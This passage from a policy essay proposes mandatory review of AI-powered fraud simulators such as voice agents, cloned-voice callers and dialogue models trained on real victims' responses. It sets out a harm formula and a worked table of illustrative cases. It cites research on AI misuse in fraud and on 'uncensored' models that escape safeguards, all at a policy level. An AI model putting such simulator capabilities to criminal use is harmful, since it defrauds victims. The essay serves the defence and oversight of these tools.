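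Liability depends on tracing the loss, though, and a scam email doesn't show which tool wrote it. Suppose a stolen simulator adds $2 million to victims' losses and they can trace 5% of that to the vendor. The vendor would expect to pay $100,000, so it would have no financial reason to spend $300,000 on security that would have prevented the theft. Liability works better for hosted tools, whose logs can show which account made a request. It works worst for published models, because nobody logs their use and the publisher may be a student who can't pay damages.

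### No new duty

Defenders of attack tools say the tools benefit the public. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* says ethical hackers test companies' security claims and find the false ones. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019) argues that restrictions don't work, citing cracked copies of Cobalt Strike.

The natural argument against mandatory review is that AI gives fraudsters little extra help. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) offers some support for this. In its tests, text models provided limited help with fraud when testers used no advanced methods to get round safeguards, although "uncensored" models scored higher.

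This result is as much evidence for review as against it. It measures how much an ordinary chatbot tells a criminal, which is the baseline for judging how much more a simulator would help. If chatbots help only a little, a finished simulator that researches victims and talks to them could add more. The case against a new duty would be much stronger if a trial showed that novices did as well with a chatbot as with a simulator.

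### Objections and replies

The objection that criminals already have other tools is sound for many products. Reviewers can account for it by comparing each simulator with the best public alternative and clearing those that add little to what criminals can already do. But it's a poor reason to exempt every simulator, because one tuned on thousands of real employees' responses may have no public equivalent.

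Makers abroad and anonymous developers would escape a national rule. Happe and colleagues concede that regulation moves slowly, can't bind criminals and leaves gaps between countries. Grinbaum and Adomaitis add that private AI developers don't depend on public grants, so governments can't use funding to influence them as they do in biology. A purchasing rule like the one for DNA would still reach a foreign vendor that wants to sell to banks and public bodies. It wouldn't reach an anonymous developer, but a developer without honest customers wouldn't have those customers' staff records either. Still, every unreviewed tool that becomes public reduces the harm a panel can prevent by restricting a similar one.

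Mandatory review would cost small firms and researchers disproportionately more. A review that took $15,000 of staff time would cost a vendor earning $10 million 0.15% of its revenue, but one earning $200,000 would lose 7.5%. Grinbaum and Adomaitis worry that strict rules could shut out less established teams. scriptjunkie (2019), in *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, notes that people without money or connections use public code to learn the trade and prove their skills. Paperwork requirements can also block harmless work. USENIX Security, a leading conference, rejected over 20% of papers in the first round after it made ethics sections compulsory, mostly for leaving the section out. A workable review would therefore need a short form, a chance to correct mistakes and no fee for small makers.

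Reviewers may also not understand the tools they review. Interviewees told Hantke and colleagues that university ethics boards often lack technical expertise, and reviewing a fraud simulator also requires knowing how criminals collect money. USENIX Security addressed a similar gap in 2025 by pairing philosophers with technical reviewers, which two interviewees said had worked well. A fraud panel could pair an engineer with an investigator, who would know whether a simulated trick resembles one that criminals use.

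A public list of risky features could guide attackers. They would learn little from a review trigger that describes outcomes, such as taking a victim from first contact to payment, because any scammer already has that goal. Test scripts and individual review decisions would be more useful to them. If a register showed that one product needed unusually strict security, thieves could use it to choose which vendor to rob, so it should give only each product's name, status and expiry date.

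Makers who review their own tools have a stake in the outcome. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) proposes an internal board with power to stop dangerous experiments for an AI that attacks simulated industrial systems. Such a board is better than none, but its members work for the organisation that wants the results. That stake can also lead a company to keep too much secret. Santa Clara University describes how two members of Salesforce's red team planned to release Meatpistol, a tool that cut the time needed to create new malicious code from days to seconds. Just before the conference, an executive forbade the release and then tried to cancel a talk the company had already approved. The decision may have been right, but the company made it too late.

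Outside reviewers can be biased too, especially if they work for competitors. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper about a major AI conference, contains conflict-of-interest rules that a fraud panel could copy. Reviewers would step aside if the maker had funded them in the past two years, if they had written a paper with the maker in the past five, or if they held a significant stake in it. Industry experts could advise but not vote.

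### One possible review

The design below makes review compulsory for a small group of products. Its numbers are illustrative.

Mandatory review covers any company, university or individual that sells a fraud simulator, runs one for others, or publishes its code, model or attack records. Anyone may build one privately without permission. This means a review panel cannot prevent someone from building a dangerous model, but it would rarely hear about one in time to do so.

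A review starts when a product meets the outcome-based trigger, which already exempts fixed scripts, and could cause serious harm. To put a number on harm, let:

- k = the number of criminal groups that would use the tool if it got out
- u = the extra money each group would take from victims in a year, beyond what it would take with its best alternative
- q = the chance that the tool gets out in a year

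Loss if the tool gets out = k × u

Expected loss = q × k × u

The uplift formula measured a criminal's profit, but reviewers need to measure victims' losses. A tool that only saves a criminal time does no harm unless the criminal uses that time to defraud more people.

Review is compulsory if k × u is at least $500,000 a year. The trigger leaves out q because a maker could otherwise avoid review by claiming excellent security, which the panel needs to check. The panel publishes standard values of k and u for common types of product, and a maker who wants to use lower values must supply evidence.

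The maker submits:

1. a list of the tool's parts, such as templates, model weights, voices and staff records, and who can copy each one
2. a trial against the best public alternative, or an admission that the tool does better
3. results with at least two underlying models
4. an account of what the tool refuses to do, and which of those limits a thief could remove
5. evidence that it helps defenders more than a safer test would
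6. the names of the people responsible for the main decisions

Two of these items come from Happe and colleagues, who ask developers to test with several models and publish an analysis of how others might alter the software. The last comes from *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* by Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), who want every important choice in a simulation of human behaviour to have an identifiable owner. They also say that whoever commissions a simulation shouldn't control its validation, so the panel may rerun any trial. Most of the form is for measurements, because some researchers in the Hantke interviews had copied their ethics statements or used a chatbot to write them.

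The panel sits within a public regulator and has five voting members: a fraud investigator, a bank payments specialist, an AI engineer, someone who supports fraud victims and a research ethicist. Members work in pairs. The panel has ten working days to clear easy cases and 30 days to decide the rest. If it misses the deadline, a hosted product may launch under standard conditions, because the panel can still stop it later, but a public release of code or weights has to wait for a decision.

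The review panel's workload looks manageable. If 40 products a year needed a full review and each review took three people ten hours apiece, the panel would spend 1,200 hours a year, less than one full-time employee works.

The panel can approve a product, refuse it or set conditions. It might require the maker to verify phone numbers before calling them, obtain live consent for a cloned voice, delete staff results after a set time, or give a model only to approved researchers. It chooses the version with the largest net benefit, which is the losses that honest use prevents minus the expected losses from misuse.

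Auditors then test a random 10% of reviewed products each year, and 10% of products whose makers declared that no review was needed. They pose as customers to see whether the vendor checks who they are. A vendor must also tell the panel when it changes the underlying model. Happe and colleagues report that one hacking agent's success rate rose 16 to 25 times with newer models, so an approval based on last year's model may be a poor guide to a product's current risk.

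After a leak, the maker must tell the panel within 24 hours, close the affected accounts and warn any customer whose staff records or voices were leaked. The panel sends banks a description of the technique but not the tool. If victims sue, the maker has a defence provided it kept to its conditions and did not hide the leak. Regular reports would also give the panel real figures for q, which nobody has now.

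### Three products under the review

All the figures in the table are invented to show how the review works. The table lists the voice agent with and without cloning, and the dialogue model as a public release and under managed access, because the panel has to compare each product with a safer version.

| | Fixed email templates | Voice agent, generic voice | Voice agent, cloned executive | Dialogue model, public | Dialogue model, managed access |
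|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups using it if it gets out (k) | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Extra taken per group (u) | $2,000 | $1 million | $2.5 million | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss if it gets out (k × u) | $20,000 | $2 million | $5 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Chance it gets out (q) | 5% | 4% | 4% | 100% | 5% |
| Expected loss | $1,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Losses prevented by honest use | Not needed | $400,000 | $450,000 | $600,000 | $480,000 |
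| Net benefit | Not needed | $320,000 | $250,000 | −$1.4 million | $380,000 |
| Verdict | No review | Approve | Refuse for now | Refuse | Approve |

The email simulator is exempt because its templates are fixed, and it falls far below the threshold anyway. That could change if the vendor replaced the templates with AI that tailors each email, which could raise u. Given the click rates from the Czybik field test and the earlier assumptions about how often a click leads to a loss and how large the loss is, each tailored email would cost victims about 19 cents more than a generic one. Ten groups would reach the threshold if each sent about 256,000 emails a year, or 700 a day, which is easy for a criminal with a working system. But this assumes that the groups would otherwise send generic spam. If they could already get equally good tailoring elsewhere, u would be close to zero, and the vendor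 could use its trial to show that.

The voice agent needs a review because it can hold a whole conversation and could cause large losses. Without conditions, the chance of a hijacked account or a fraudulent customer might be 25% a year. Even with a generic voice, the expected loss would then be $500,000, more than the $400,000 that honest use prevents. Verified phone numbers, security keys for customers and strict limits on calls reduce the 25% chance to 4%, and the panel approves the agent.

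Cloning the executive's voice is harder to justify. Suppose the vendor has 500 customers that lose an average of $20,000 a year to phone fraud, or $10 million in total. Tests with a generic voice cut those losses by 4%, and tests with the cloned voice by 4.5%. The clone prevents another $50,000 of losses but adds $120,000 of expected loss. The panel would approve it if a trial showed that cloned-voice tests cut losses by more than 5.2%, or if the vendor could reduce q to below about 1.7%. No such trial exists yet, so the vendor would have to run one, perhaps comparing cloned-voice calls with calls the executives make themselves.

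The dialogue model was trained on records of what had worked on real people. Publishing the model lets anyone download it, so q is 100% and no conditions apply afterwards. Managed access keeps 80% of the defensive benefit, because most makers of fraud detectors can apply for it, and cuts the expected loss from $2 million to $100,000. Managed access is better even if only three criminal groups would use the public model, so their exact number hardly affects the choice.

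The decision depends mainly on u, the extra money each group would take with the simulator compared with its best alternative. Public release becomes the better option only if u is below about $3,200. If ordinary models closed half of this gap each year and the benefits stayed the same, u would fall from $50,000 to that level in four years. The panel should therefore refuse publication for a fixed period and then reconsider.

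As its maker might point out, nobody has shown that such records make a model better at fraud, but the panel doesn't need to be sure that they do. If the model adds either nothing or the full $50,000 per group, public release would be better only when the panel is about 94% sure that it adds nothing.
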